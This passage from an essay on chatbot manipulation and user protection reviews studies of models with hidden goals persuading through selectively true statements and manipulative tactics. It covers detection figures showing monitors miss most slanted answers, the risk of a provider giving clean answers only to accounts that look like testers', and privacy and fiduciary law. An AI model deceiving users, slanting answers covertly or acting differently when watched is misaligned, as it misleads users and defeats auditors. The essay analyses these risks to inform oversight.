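| False claims when it argued for the theory | 23% | 6% |

A one-sentence instruction to the model reduced its misleading effect by nearly two-thirds and left its useful effect almost intact. This was partly because the model did not promote the theory in about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to. Often it began by setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and people's belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64 per cent of the usual size.

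The effect that remained came mostly from true but selectively chosen statements, which fact-checkers cannot flag one by one. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by a team at Google DeepMind, reports a similar result. One version of the model had a hidden goal but was told not to invent information or deceive people. On political questions, it was still more persuasive than a set of one-sided information cards, and not detectably less persuasive than a version told to use manipulative tactics. On health, however, the more honest version was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences.

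An accuracy rule can protect Ruth from the firm behind her tax software if the model's provider gives the rule priority over the firm's instructions. Training a model to refuse, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-5.2, may be harder for a deployer to get around. Neither safeguard protects her from the provider, which writes the rules and trains the model.

### Why detectors miss what changes minds

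If a program could recognise manipulation in a chatbot's answers, regulators and journalists could check on providers from outside. Shen and colleagues tested whether existing detectors identify the conversations that change people's beliefs. They applied nine scores from earlier research to their 1,035 conversations and compared each score with how far the person's belief had moved. Eight had almost no correlation with belief change (between −0.05 and 0.04). The best, a general rating of persuasiveness from 1 to 5, had a correlation of 0.137.

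Their explanation is that these detectors classify language, whereas beliefs change in the reader. Someone may recognise flattery and ignore it, but be persuaded by a calm paragraph of selected statistics that a detector of guilt trips or false urgency would not flag. In the DeepMind study, for example, the model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3 per cent of its replies on political questions when told to use such tactics, and in 8.8 per cent when it only had a hidden goal, but it was not detectably more persuasive when told to use them.

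Some of the failure may come from the measurement. People's ratings moved a good deal for reasons unrelated to the assistant's tactics, and no detector can predict random changes. The models that Shen and colleagues used to predict belief change did much better, but they also had each person's initial rating, which is an advantage because someone who starts at 95 out of 100 has little room to move up.

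Detecting a hidden slant in an answer is a different task, whether or not the slant persuades anyone. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tested detection under easy conditions. They defined ten kinds of "hidden intention", including covert product promotion, political slant and invented consensus ("most people think..."). They set up small models to answer 4,000 prompts, with half of the answers containing an obvious example of one kind. Other models judged the answers, and were only sometimes given the kind to look for.

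| Judge | Knew the kind: false alarms | Knew the kind: missed | Did not know: false alarms | Did not know: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 12% | 19% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 18% | 10% | 27% |
| o3 | 10% | 22% | 3% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15% | 7% | 66% | 2% |

An outside auditor will seldom know what to look for. The newer GPT-5.4 missed more than GPT-4.1 did. Giving the judges all ten definitions at once helped overall, but they still did worse than when they knew which kind to look for.

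Even the better figures become useless when slanted answers are rare. Suppose that one answer in 100 is slanted and an auditor runs GPT-4.1, knowing the kind, on 100,000 answers. It will catch 880 of the 1,000 slanted ones. It will also flag 9,900 of the 99,000 clean ones, so

share of flags that are correct = 880 ÷ (880 + 9,900) ≈ 8 per cent.

For even half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10 per cent to below 1 per cent.

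Srivastav and colleagues conclude that detection alone cannot protect users, but their categories cover more than manipulation. They include excessive caution, and their example of emotional manipulation in a real product is a reply in which Grok 3 mocked a user for ordering a family-size pizza. The reply is rude, but it is hard to see a hidden aim in it.

An auditor can also assess many answers together. If a chatbot slanted one answer in ten on some subject, the same detector would flag about 178 answers in 1,000, compared with 100 for an honest chatbot. That difference is too large to be chance. The auditor would need to know how often the detector flags honest answers on the subject, and Srivastav and colleagues consider how to define honest answers an unsolved problem. The auditor would also need the answers that real users receive, because a provider could give unslanted answers to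 any account that looked like a tester's.

### Duties of loyalty

The law forbids doctors and lawyers from using their clients' secrets against them. They are fiduciaries, meaning they have a legal duty to act in another person's interest. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the legal scholar Jack Balkin argued that companies that invite people's trust and collect their data should have similar duties. Under his proposal, a company could earn money from its users but could not use what it knew about them to betray them. For instance, a provider could charge Ruth for its service but could not use her fear of losing her insurance to sell her a bad policy.

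In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to imposing a duty of loyalty to users on companies funded by targeted advertising. They argued that a doctor can usually earn a living by serving patients well, but such a company profits from studying its users and holding their attention. Its directors also have duties to shareholders. A duty of loyalty to users would therefore either change very little or require the company to abandon its business. Khan and Pozen also worried that lawmakers would adopt it instead of stronger measures, such as restricting targeted advertising or breaking up dominant companies.

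Balkin replied that directors' duties to shareholders have never permitted them to break the law, so a legal duty to users would come first. His reply addresses the conflict between duties, but providers would still be tempted to put profit ahead of users. That temptation is weaker for a provider that relies on subscriptions than for one that relies on advertising, and several providers now use both. The comparison with doctors also fits chatbots better than it fits social networks, since people come to a chatbot for advice and tell it why they need it.

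The proposal has made little progress in US federal law. The Data Care Act would have given online services duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality. Senators introduced it in four successive Congresses between 2018 and 2023, but none passed it. In November 2025 Jennifer King, who led the study of six developers' privacy policies, told a House subcommittee that general-purpose chatbots have "no fiduciary or professional responsibility" to put users' well-being above their business model, as Christakis notes.

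### European law on beliefs and manipulation

The GDPR includes political opinions, religious and philosophical beliefs, and health in its "special categories" of data, which companies may process only under listed exceptions, such as the person's explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection extends to data that reveal this information indirectly. If Ruth lived in the EU, it would therefore probably cover a provider's guess about her vote, even though she never stated a preference.

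Practice does not always match these rules. Dash and colleagues found that 7 per cent of ChatGPT's notes contained special-category data, and that 54 per cent of participants had at least one such note. Consent can also be a weak protection, because people agree to things to get on with what they were doing. But the researchers could see the notes only because the law gives users a right of access to their data.

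The EU's AI Act addresses the steering itself. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, and systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only to systems that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* points out that this threshold excludes lesser harms, which may add up across a society.

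The threshold of significant harm matters in the cases researchers have studied. The airline assistant that recommended a voucher to a customer short of money exploited his economic situation, but a court might not consider his $270 loss significant harm. Slanted answers about a ballot measure might do almost no harm to each voter and still change the result.

Srivastav and colleagues argue that the ban is hard to enforce because nobody can reliably detect manipulation in a chatbot's answers. That is true for an outsider who has only the answers, but an investigator who can demand the hidden instructions, training records and internal messages has more evidence. If an airline has instructed its chatbot to promote the voucher, the investigator can find the motive in those instructions without a classifier. Regulators still need to know which company to investigate, and for that they will probably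 depend on employees who speak up or users who compare their answers.

### Warrants

Warrant requirements limit what the state can do with chat logs, but not what the provider can do with them. EFF argues that the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment protects chat logs as it protects letters and emails, so the police should have to show a judge probable cause and specify what they are looking for before they can obtain them. A demand for the names of everyone who typed a certain phrase would often fail that test, because the police would be using the records to find a suspect. EFF wants AI companies to fight such demands in court, tell users before handing anything over so that they can object, and publish how many demands they receive. It notes that OpenAI explicitly acknowledges the need for a warrant, and thinks that Anthropic could be more precise.

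These commitments depend on a company's willingness to resist a government that also regulates it. That willingness matters less if the company cannot supply the data. For years the police demanded that Google identify everyone who had been near a certain place at a certain time, and Google complied. It then made such mass searches of location data technically difficult, if not impossible. Similarly, a provider that could not read its users' old conversations would have little to give the police or a buyer at a bankruptcy auction.
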